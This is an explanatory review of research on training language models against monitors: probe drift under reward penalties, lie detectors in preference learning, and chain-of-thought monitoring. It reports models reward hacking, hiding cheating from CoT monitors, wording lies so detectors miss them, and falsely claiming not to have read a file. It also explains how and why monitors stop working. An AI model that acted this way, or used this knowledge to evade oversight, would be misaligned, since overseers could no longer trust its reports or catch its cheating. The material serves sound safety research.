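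These averages do not show that training can exploit a pattern in a monitor's errors. For example, if there are ten equally common styles of hack, a monitor that always catches nine and never the tenth catches 90% of hacks before training. But the nine styles earn a reward of 0.5 each and the tenth earns 3.5, so training favours the tenth until the monitor catches almost nothing. When errors are random, every style is equally likely to be caught, so the model cannot gain by switching styles.

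Similarly, the real judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training in the first three seeds, as hacks took forms it was more likely to miss. Three other judges not used in that training lost 30% to 34% on the same runs. Adding a second judge may therefore help less than its accuracy on its own suggests. More capable judges lost less accuracy when Wong and colleagues trained against them, though all the judges performed similarly beforehand.

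Developers cannot copy the simulated monitors, which work by flipping correct labels, because they would need to know those labels. But they can train on easier problems, where honest work earns more reward. On an easier set, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all of them on the standard set.

### Drift from a reward alone

When Wong and colleagues used the deception probe as a detached penalty, its score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had trained similar probes at five of the model's 36 layers but penalised only the score from layer 22. Scores fell at layer 22 and, to a lesser extent, at layer 18. They did not fall at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

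They also trained a probe on hacks from the first three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. When they reran those three seeds, which presented the problems in the same order, the model neither hacked nor drifted. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its score for the same text fell by 0.32 (confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27). Three seeds are few, but the confidence interval for their drift was narrow, from −0.01 to 0.01. The result also means a developer cannot infer from good behaviour that the monitor still works.

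In another run, the model never hacked, but the deception probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. By step 400 it flagged almost none. Removing these false alarms had also made real hacks harder to detect. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training.

Detaching the score removes any gradient that would directly lower the score of a fixed text, so this drift must arise indirectly. It may be spillover, since the same weights produce the activations and the text, and making a flagged answer less likely may weaken the internal feature that the probe detects. But spillover would not obviously explain why the drift was concentrated near the penalised layer, and the cause remains uncertain.

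Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but tended to produce more drift. In the most extreme setting, the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and rose gradually with the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that the monitor did not flag. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the probe did not drift, though the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed.

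Dropping answers with perfect labels removed every successful hack, but four of ten runs still learned to hack. An answer that replaced the tests and also solved the problem did not count as a hack, so training kept rewarding the replacement of tests.

### How far the experiments disagree

Wong and colleagues show that a reward penalty alone can produce substantial drift, whereas Fel and colleagues found that the original probe mostly kept working when its scores were detached. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could explain the contrasting results.

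| | Countdown | Harmful answers | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| Probe | Linear | Linear | Nonlinear, combines all tokens |
| Penalty | Relative to other attempts in the group | Proportional to the score | Fixed amount above a threshold |
| Training | 150 updates | 50 updates, with longer runs of 400 to 1,000 | 400 updates |
| Seeds | 3 | 1 | 10 |
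| Original probe under a detached score | Balanced accuracy 0.98 → 0.87 to 0.90 | AUROC 0.87 → 0.84 to 0.86 | Score for the same text down 0.24 |

Some of the disagreement may come from the use of different measures. For example, if hacks score 0.7 and honest answers 0.3, a threshold of 0.48 separates them. If every score then falls by 0.24, hacks score 0.46 and honest answers 0.06, so the monitor no longer flags anything. The AUROC is still 1.0, because every hack still scores above every honest answer. The AUROC in the harmfulness experiments therefore could not have revealed such a shift. Different measures cannot explain all of the disagreement, though, because Countdown's balanced accuracy could have revealed it.

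The texts also differed. Fel and colleagues tested the probe on stored texts that the trained model had not written, while Wong and colleagues followed drift on texts the model produced during training, where the penalty was acting. A model could learn to represent its new texts differently without changing the probe's results on old ones. But this does not explain the fall from 89% to 48%, which Wong and colleagues measured on stored texts from other runs.

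False alarms are a more likely explanation. In Countdown, the penalty weakened as attempts in a group began to earn similar rewards, so it had little effect once the model solved nearly every puzzle. A fixed threshold, however, keeps penalising honest answers for as long as the probe flags them. This explanation fits the run in which every flagged answer was honest, and may also explain why probes drifted on new seeds without any hacking. The harmfulness experiments fit less well, because their penalty did not fade and the probe still worked. But those experiments were short, and AUROC could have missed a general fall in scores.

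Training length could matter too, though the difference is modest. Wong and colleagues used about 102,000 attempts (400 updates of 256), compared with about 77,000 in Countdown. Hacking itself may matter more, since the programming runs that learned to hack against the deception probe drifted once hacking was common, whereas in Countdown peeking stopped almost immediately. But other programming runs drifted without any hacking, so hacking cannot be the full explanation. The runs in which the original probe kept working for 400 or 1,000 updates used a frozen copy, so they are weak evidence about a detached score read from the model itself. Fel and colleagues leave open the effect of longer training.

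The most useful next experiment would be to swap the two penalties. Researchers could use Countdown's fading penalty on the programming problems and the fixed threshold on Countdown, with the same probe, ten seeds and at least 400 updates. They would need to measure AUROC and the share of hacks caught at the original threshold, on both stored and new texts. If drift now occurred on Countdown, under the fixed threshold, persistent false alarms would be the likely cause. If it still occurred on the programming problems instead, the model or the task would matter more. A matching run scored by a frozen copy of the model would show how much the original probe deteriorates when scoring doesn't use the trained model's activations.

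## Using lie detectors in training

A lie detector is a monitor that estimates whether a model's answer is deceptive, in this case using a probe on the model's activations. Human raters may reward lies they don't recognise, and a detector could help correct this. Developers can use it in training to lower the reward of any answer it flags, as with the probes for reward hacking, or to pick out answers for people to check more closely when they label the training data.

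Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the labelling version, which they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). They assume that cheap labellers miss lies and tend to prefer answers that contain them, while expensive labellers recognise lies. Expensive labellers first judge a small sample, which developers use to train the detector. The detector then checks the remaining answers. Expensive labellers judge the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the others.

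Lie detectors are attractive because they reduce the cost of finding lies. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, 12,000 of 120,000 answers are lies, and 3,000 expensive labels are enough to train a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. The detector flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 truthful answers, and labeling these brings the total to 18,000 expensive labels. Using 18,000 labels on randomly chosen answers would catch only 15% of the lies.

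A model trained on the resulting labels may become honest, or it may keep deceiving in ways the detector misses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, call SOLiD a promising defence, but SOLiD leaves an incentive to lie. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under their rewards is still to tell lies the detector misses.

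### The detection rate at which honesty pays

In the experiments, a truthful answer is worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Honesty pays better when this is less than 1, so when d is above 1/3. More generally, if an undetected lie earns U, the truth T and a detected lie C, honesty pays better when

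d > (U − T) / (U − C)

A harsher penalty lowers the share of lies the detector needs to catch. If the penalty for a detected lie were 4 instead of 1, the detector would need to catch only one lie in six.

False alarms don't affect the threshold in SOLiD, because an expensive labeller reviews each flagged answer and will see when it is true. They raise the threshold if developers save money by penalising every flagged answer without a review. If the detector flags a share f of truthful answers, the average reward for honesty is 1 − 2f and the threshold rises to (1 + 2f)/3, which is 40% when f is 10%.

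When Cundy and Gleave trained a model with a detector that catches 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers were lies. By the calculation above, such a detector should be more than good enough, since lying earns 0.29 on average and honesty earns 1.

### The experiments on DolusChat

Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each conversation gives an assistant background facts and a user's question, then includes one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, a faulty filter has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and adds that usage is up 12%.

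The detector is a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the conversations. Its AUROC is 0.993. It catches about 68% of lies when its threshold is set to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when the threshold is set to flag 1%. Cundy and Gleave varied this threshold to get detectors with different detection rates. They simulated the labellers with the formula that RLHF uses for preferences. With the rewards above, a simulated labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time.

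They trained models on these labels with DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, a reward model fitted to the labels scored groups of eight answers. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and in a check it agreed with people 91% of the time. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
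|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of answers once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detection rates.

The detector read only the original model's activations, so the deceptive models evaded it through their wording. In one test question, a museum exhibit credits a company with an environmental achievement it never made, and the user asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The detector rated a plain "yes" over 99.9% likely to be a lie, even in Russian or in verse. A model trained with GRPO answered that the exhibit was based on public company reports and needed no independent verification, and the detector rated that answer less than 0.1% likely to be a lie.

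### Why catching 57% of lies was not enough

The threshold of 1/3 applies to the lies the model tells, but the detection rate measured beforehand is an average over the lies in the dataset. Training favours the lies the detector tends to miss, as with the styles of hack in the programming experiments. To make honesty the better choice, the detector must catch more than a third of lies in every style the model can find.

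During GRPO, however, the score comes from the reward model, which has to learn from the labels which lies the detector misses. A detector that catches 95% of lies leaves few examples of undetected ones, so the reward model may treat nearly all lies as bad. Cundy and Gleave examined this with a second reward model trained on each answer's exact reward, which gave it direct information about which lies the detector had missed. It recognised about 70% of the undetected lies when the detection rate was around 60%, but only 35% when the rate was 88% and almost none when it was near 100%.

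With this better-informed reward model, GRPO needed a detection rate about 15 percentage points higher to produce honest models. A detector may therefore seem safe partly because the reward model is too weak to learn which lies the detector misses, and a stronger reward model could remove that protection.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole effect. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the share of lies in the trained model's answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. But a small change in the reward model could be enough to change behaviour almost completely, because once the reward model scores the best available lie slightly above the truth, training keeps favouring that lie.

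False alarms may also reveal a detector's blind spots. In a preliminary test, Cundy and Gleave penalised every flagged answer without reviewing it. Skipping the review would save 48,600 expensive labels in a typical setup. The trained models were mostly honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again between 90% and 100%, where the detector also flagged many truthful answers. Average rewards can't explain the increase, because even with 10% false alarms, honesty earns a higher average reward than lying at any detection rate above 40%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the penalised truthful answers give the reward model more information about what triggers the detector. The evidence for the increase is weak, though, and includes one unusually deceptive run.

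### Exploration and staying close to the original model

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and scores them, so it can find and reinforce an evasive phrasing. DPO trains on only one fixed pair per question, and its models lied at a rate closer to the labellers' overall preference for lies. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the simulated labellers preferred the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers.

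Comparing GRPO with DPO does not isolate the effect of exploration, because the two methods also have different losses and only GRPO uses a separate reward model. A better test would vary the amount of exploration within one method. DPO isn't safe in general, since training OLMo-3-7B with it made the model more sycophantic even though the preference pairs hardly showed sycophancy.

GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in this case a copy fine-tuned on the preferred answers before GRPO began. Training maximises

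reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the reference model's. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth. If the reward model reproduces the intended rewards, evasion therefore pays only if it adds less than 1/β to the divergence. That limit is 10 at the default β of 0.1 and 1,000 at a β of 0.001.

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time, while higher values reduced lying towards zero. β mattered much less with a detector that caught about 91% of lies. At the lowest β, evasion also made the answers repetitive. They all began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and continued with a vague reference to the facts.

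This protection requires an honest reference model. The reference model in these experiments rarely lied, but a strong penalty for moving away from a deceptive one would help preserve its deception. Cundy and Gleave also question whether the approach is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β.

The effect of model size is unclear, since models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no consistent trend in how often they lied after GRPO. Detectors work better on larger models, with an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters and 0.995 at 70 billion, but larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

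### Deception probes and checkable rewards

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied deception probes in reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. According to Wong and colleagues, it shows that training against a probe can produce either honesty or obfuscation, whether the probe's score is a penalty on the reward or sends a gradient into the activations. When the score was part of the loss, models changed their representations in ways that evaded the probe.

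The two groups disagree about penalties on the reward. Wong and colleagues found drift under such penalties, which they describe as contrary to the earlier work. Differences in the setups could matter. Wong and colleagues' model discovered its hack without special preparation, while they say that earlier setups, including that of Taufeeque and colleagues, used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to encourage hacking.

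FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work, is optimistic about probes. Its essay *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that typical reinforcement learning is less likely to defeat a probe than a monitor that reads only text. It reasons that suppressing the existing representations a model depends on tends to harm performance, and that training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. It also reports a surprising lack of optimisation against probes in FAR.AI's own experiments with checkable rewards.

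The drift in Qwen3-4B under a reward penalty weakens the second reason. The first reason has better support, because refitted probes recovered the concept in the experiments on Countdown and harmful answers. However, a refitted probe may need to be specific to the task. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that, after training, refitted probes for the task itself still separated hacked code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

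### Payoffs and probes that change during training

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a different kind of dishonesty, in which a model bluffs because it is rewarded for a claim that nobody checks. In their main task, a 3-billion-parameter model is given facts and rules and must say whether a goal follows from them. The model receives a reward of b for answering "derivable", even without a proof. It receives r for answering "underivable", but only if it also gives a correct list of everything that does follow. If the model produces a correct list with probability p, then on a problem where the goal does not follow, its average reward is pr for answering honestly and b for bluffing.

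At the start p was 0.77, and Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards so that honesty earned 5% less than bluffing. In all four runs the model bluffed more at first, but honesty later recovered, and after 160 updates the model was honest on 68% to 85% of these problems. Practice had raised p to about 0.86, so honesty now earned more reward than bluffing. The model ended up bluffing in all four control runs, where honest answers earned the same average reward at the start, but the reward was random and didn't depend on whether the list was correct.

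Comparing average rewards before training is therefore not enough to predict how training will end. Practice increased the reward for honesty in this task, but with a lie detector it can increase the reward for deception, because the model gets better at wording lies that the detector misses.

The same experiments show that a probe's scores can drift even when training never uses them. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to detect whether a logic problem's goal followed from its rules. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still separated derivable from underivable problems (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99), but the scores had moved past its original threshold, so it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, as the models themselves did. In models that were honest after training, the original threshold still gave 91% to 99.6% accuracy.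 The probe detects the right answer to these problems rather than deception, so a lie detector might drift differently.

Cundy and Gleave found a related pattern in the model that lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would catch more of these lies but also flag more truthful answers. Developers would need correctly labelled answers from the trained model to choose the new threshold, because the original data contain few lies of the new kind.

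Detectors can also fail because the lies are unfamiliar. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned language models to detect lies told by open models. On kinds of cases absent from the training data, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat models only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better. A probe trained on one set of lies faces the same problem, although these detectors are not probes.

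Even the tests of lie detectors are hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) argues that a good test needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and finds that many models trained for such tests don't meet this condition. DolusChat avoids part of the problem by counting an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts facts in the prompt. This makes the labels clear but doesn't establish what the model believes, so a high detection rate on DolusChat may not carry over to lies about things only the model knows.

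## Penalising written reasoning, or only the answer

A chain of thought is easier to monitor than activations because people and other models can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI monitored the chain of thought for reward hacking while they trained a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model had to change a codebase so that its unit tests, small programs that check the code, would pass. A weaker model, GPT-4o, looked for attempts to pass the tests without doing the work.

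During training, the model found two tricks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that makes the testing software skip a test. Both leave a recognisable command in the code, so the researchers could later find them with a text search and check how many of them GPT-4o had detected.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks together |
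|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and CoT | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Reading the CoT added few false alarms. About 77% of the attempts the CoT monitor flagged contained one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the monitor that saw only actions, and some of the rest contained other hacks. But the comparison covers only hacks simple enough to find with a text search. The CoT monitor also found more elaborate ones, such as decompiling a leftover file that contained the reference solution, but nobody knows how many of those it missed.

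### The monitor's verdict in the reward

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model on similar coding tasks. This time the model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the tests but failed at least one after the researchers undid the edits. GPT-4o now read only the CoT.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, cheating rose steadily. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all of it, because the model planned its cheating openly. In a second run, an attempt earned the reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

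A drop in cheating can therefore leave developers worse off. For example, if cheating falls from 60% of attempts to 30% while the monitor's detection rate falls from 95% to 5%, undetected cheating rises from 3% of all attempts to 28.5%.

The reward explains why training moves in this direction. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time and attempts with edited tests always pass. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.4. If the model plans the edit in its CoT, it triggers the monitor and gets a reward of 0. If it edits the tests without mentioning it, it gets a reward of 1. Editing without mentioning it is the semantic evasion that Wong and colleagues saw with their probe.

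The failure occurred partly because the monitor, GPT-4o, was shown only the CoT. Simple hacks such as editing a test file are obvious to anyone who looks at the model's actions, and Baker and colleagues point out that they could succeed only because of this restriction. More complex hacks may be hard to carry out without writing down a plan, but the experiment did not test those.

The researchers also tried using the monitor only as a filter, sampling up to 32 attempts per task and keeping the first one it accepted. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions under this filter than the ordinary model did, with no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted solutions began to include many more cheats, while the ordinary model's cheating rate stayed low. But midway through training, the filter often rejected all 32 of the ordinary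 model's attempts.

In principle, a developer could train against the monitor for a while and stop before the model learns to evade it. The researchers could tell when evasion began only because their tasks allowed them to measure cheating directly, which is rarely possible in practice. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by using slightly weaker or more expensive models and putting no strong pressure on the CoT.

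A small open model can learn the same evasion. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass a visible set of programming tests while avoiding a CoT monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the resulting model's hacks. The researchers chose this checkpoint because it concealed its failures, so the figure shows how far evasion can go rather than how often it happens.

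### Text and computation

Penalties on reasoning do not always have this effect, and *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of when they do. A reward on the reasoning acts on its text, while a reward on the output acts on the computation that produces the output. The two overlap because the model uses the text it has already written to generate the rest, so a written CoT is part of the computation. But the model can also compute in its activations, which a grader that reads only the text cannot see.

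It matters whether the two rewards conflict. They do if a model loses reward for writing openly about the steps that lead to a good output.

| Relation | Reward on the output | Reward on the CoT | Effect of open reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | For passing tests that the model can edit | Penalty for mentioning edits to the tests | Lowers the reward |
| Orthogonal | For a correct answer to a maths problem | Bonus for numbering the steps | Makes no difference |
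| Aligned | For the correct sum of a long column of figures | Bonus for writing down each running total | Raises the reward |

When the rewards for the answer and the written reasoning conflict, the model can earn both only by doing the rewarded computation without writing the text that would reveal it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues as evidence that such a conflict can obfuscate the chain of thought. Orthogonal rewards do not penalise the model for revealing its computation, and aligned rewards encourage it to do so.

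A developer can't judge a penalty on the CoT from its wording alone, because whether it conflicts with the output reward depends on what that reward actually reinforces. If the developers in the coding experiment locked the test files, editing them would no longer earn any reward, and a penalty for mentioning edits would give the model no reason to hide them. Conversely, an unnoticed flaw in the tests can make a harmless penalty conflict with the output reward.

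Conflict also does not guarantee concealment. In the example where honest attempts earn 0.4, if the model can't edit the tests successfully without first writing a plan, silent cheating earns nothing and planned cheating earns 1 minus the penalty. Honest attempts then earn the most whenever the penalty is above 0.6. The monitor covers everything the cheating requires, like the monitor in the earlier two-number example that measured the whole total instead of one part.

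### When the model has to think in writing

How often a model needs to write its reasoning down depends partly on its architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains this for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Information in a transformer flows from lower layers to higher ones, and a result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the chain of thought.

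That means a model has to write some of its reasoning down, but the writing need not be readable. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to pretraining on human text, which leaves models inclined to use words in their ordinary meanings. They also distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model may write out reasoning it could have done silently, which also helps a monitor, but training can remove this habit more easily than it can remove a necessity.

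Both ideas help explain why reasoning stayed readable in the ordinary coding runs. No reward applied to the reasoning text, so the model was not penalised for stating its plan openly, and it had already learned from human writing to plan in words. Training on outcomes alone can even make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and found that monitorability sometimes improved early in training. This depended strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

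A limit on length is a harder case, because it does not single out any content. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a reward for short reasoning. A language model then rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for legibility and for *coverage*, which is whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They combined the two ratings into one score.

| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
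|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

These losses are small, but they come from a penalty unrelated to misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues describe a CoT as an intermediate representation that training shapes to produce good outputs, and that a monitor then reuses for a different purpose. When training penalises length, it keeps the words that help with the answer, and remarks useful only to a monitor are among the easiest to drop.

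Models' need for written reasoning is also shrinking. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors and could do many more tasks without any chain of thought (CoT). Forbidding such a model from writing about a behaviour therefore blocks fewer of the ways it could carry out that behaviour.

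### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

The obvious precaution is to let the grader see only the answer. To find out whether that protects the CoT, write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. The model writes z first and then y, so the probability of a whole attempt is

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Let R(y) be a reward that depends only on the answer. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward by moving the weights along the *policy gradient*, which is

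average of R(y) × [∇ln p(z | x) + ∇ln p(y | x, z)]

Each ∇ln term is the change in the weights that would make that piece of text more likely. In practice, developers subtract the average reward of similar attempts from R(y), as in GRPO.

The grader never reads z, but both terms can change it. The term for the answer changes weights that the model also uses to write its reasoning. If training makes the model avoid a subject in its answers, the model may generalise and avoid it in the CoT too. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one cause of "feedback spillover".

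Their other cause is the term for the reasoning. It multiplies ∇ln p(z | x) by the reward for the answer, so training reinforces any reasoning that tends to come before approved answers. Averaging over the answers that might follow a given z makes this explicit. The term becomes

average of V(z) × ∇ln p(z | x)

where V(z) is the average reward of the answers that follow z. A reward on the answer therefore contains a reward on the reasoning, and if innocent-looking reasoning leads to innocent-looking answers more often, V(z) favours it.

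This second cause can stop the CoT from mentioning cheating even when the CoT and the answer share no weights. Suppose a model always cheats. Let p be the chance that its CoT mentions the cheating, and q the chance that the model then admits it in its answer. If the CoT doesn't mention it, the answer never does. A grader that subtracts 1 for every admission imposes an average penalty of p × q. Suppose one parameter controls p and another controls q in the same way, and both probabilities start at 0.8. Since p and q play identical roles in the penalty, gradient descent lowers them together. When the average penalty has fallen from 0.64 to 0.01, both are 0.1, so the CoT doesn't mention the cheating in nine attempts out of ten.

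The result changes if mentioning the cheating helps the model carry it out. Suppose a successful cheat gets a reward of 1, and cheating always succeeds after a mention but only half the time without one. An attempt with a mention then gets an average reward of 1 − q, and a silent one gets 0.5. At first q is 0.8, so silence gets the higher reward. If the model learns to leave the admission out of its answer and q drops below 0.5, open reasoning gets the higher reward. A hard task can therefore protect the CoT if the model learns to keep the admission out of its answer before open reasoning has disappeared.

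### Three penalties that never touched the reasoning

Marks and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on small puzzles, rewarding it for solving them and applying a penalty based only on its output. In a puzzle about objects that do or do not activate a detector, the model reasoned, then gave its answer and a short explanation. The penalty applied to the word "detector" in that output, but the word also became rarer in the chain of thought and disappeared from it in some runs.

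Their other experiments involved actual cheating. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the target, so an honest answer was always marked wrong. To pass, the model had to alter the checking program or read the target in the program's file, where it was labelled "ground truth".

When Marks and colleagues penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost disappeared from the chain of thought too, but the model kept reading the target and did just as well on the task. The model typically wrote "answer" instead. A search for the phrase would miss this, but a monitor that understands the sentence would not.

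They therefore replaced the word penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised the model for talking about reading the checking program. The judge saw the model's explanation of each command but neither the command nor the CoT. As training went on, the model mentioned the checking program less often in its explanations and in its CoT. Early on, the model openly stated in its CoT that it had read the file, but later it tended to work on the puzzle again without mentioning the file. In most attempts, the model claimed in its output that it could not read the file, although it read the file in the same turn.

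Because the altered target makes honest solutions fail, the pass rate shows how much the model still cheats. After 10,000 attempts, it was 82.6%, about 11 points lower than without the penalty. In one longer run of 40,000 attempts, the pass rate reached 87%, while the judge's score for the CoT fell to 0.05. The model, penalised only for its explanations, had kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

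In a comment on the research note, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objects that the hack takes little or no reasoning and that the model was trained on a single task, where it can learn very specific habits. Both points matter because a model that can read a file without planning to does no worse if its reasoning never mentions the file, and a real training run covers many tasks, most of which would not reward the same omission. Marks and colleagues reply that they did not have to search for the effect, since the two word penalties were the first they tried. They adjusted the judge's prompt several times, but only to get the penalty on the output to work.

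### Separating the answer from the reasoning

Because the problem arises from shared weights, one remedy is to use two models, a "mind" that writes the CoT and a "face" that writes the answer. Changes to the face's weights then cannot alter the mind. The research note adapts this idea from a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Marks and colleagues tried it on the detector puzzle by training both models together. The results varied widely. The mind kept using the word "detector" in some runs, but in others the word still became rare.

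These mixed results may arise because separate weights don't remove the other cause of spillover. If the mind's reward still depends on what the face writes, training favours reasoning that leads the face towards approved answers. The face reads the CoT before it writes, so a CoT full of the word "detector" makes that word more likely to appear in the answer.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the later paper by the same group, adds a remedy called *reward targeting*. Let T be the reward for the task and C the penalty on the answer. Ordinary training uses T − C for every token in the attempt. Reward targeting uses the penalty only for the tokens of the answer, so the update becomes

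average of [T × ∇ln p(z | x) + (T − C) × ∇ln p(y | x, z)]

Training no longer reinforces the chain of thought for leading to an answer that the grader scores highly. But if the same weights produce both the chain of thought and the answer, training that changes the answer can still change the chain of thought.

The example with p and q shows how the remedies combine. In the table, "shared" means a single number controls both probabilities. Every row starts with both at 80% and ends when the average penalty is 0.01.

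| Weights for CoT and answer | Does the penalty count in the CoT's update? | CoT mentions the cheating | Answer admits it after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Separate | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Shared | No | 10% | 10% |
| Separate | No | 80% | 1.25% |

Neither remedy helps by itself here, but together they preserve the CoT completely. Real models, however, can learn to treat reasoning and answers differently even with shared weights, so either remedy alone might help somewhat. A commenter on the research note suggests giving the CoT and the answer separate vocabularies to make that distinction easier to learn.

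Protecting the CoT in this way has a drawback when the penalty targets the behaviour itself. Suppose the grader penalises an answer containing instructions for a weapon. With reward targeting, nothing discourages the model from planning those instructions in its CoT, and training may even encourage the plan if a complete answer earns a high task reward. Only the part of the model that writes the answer learns to leave the instructions out, so the model keeps planning them, though the developer can still see the plan in the CoT.

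### Faulty rewards without any penalty

Keeping the CoT out of the grader's view removes the direct pressure on it, but the reasoning still changes. Yan and Hewitt studied a simpler case, with no monitor or penalty, in which the output reward rewarded the wrong thing. They trained three open models, two versions of gpt-oss and one of Nemotron, on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy with the correct reward and another with a faulty one. The training update covered the CoT as well as the output.

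A second language model, the monitor, then read the prompt and the CoT and judged whether the first model was pursuing the stated task. The last column of the table scores the monitor from 0 to 1. The score is high only if the monitor flags the hacks that the faulty reward caused and does not flag other attempts. All figures are averages over the three models.

| Task | What the faulty reward paid for | Hacks with the correct reward | Hacks with the faulty reward | Monitorability score |
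|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Compare two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a program | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. A more capable monitor did better on the other two tasks but not on this one, because the CoT contained little for it to find.

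The experiment only partly measured what the title claims, that faulty rewards degrade monitorability. The models hardly hacked before training, so the detection rate for these hacks could not have fallen from an earlier, higher level. Monitorability was low as the hacks appeared. The programming task comes closer to showing real degradation. In some runs, the CoT of the gpt-oss models shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", while in others it still included a draft of the program that the monitor could check.

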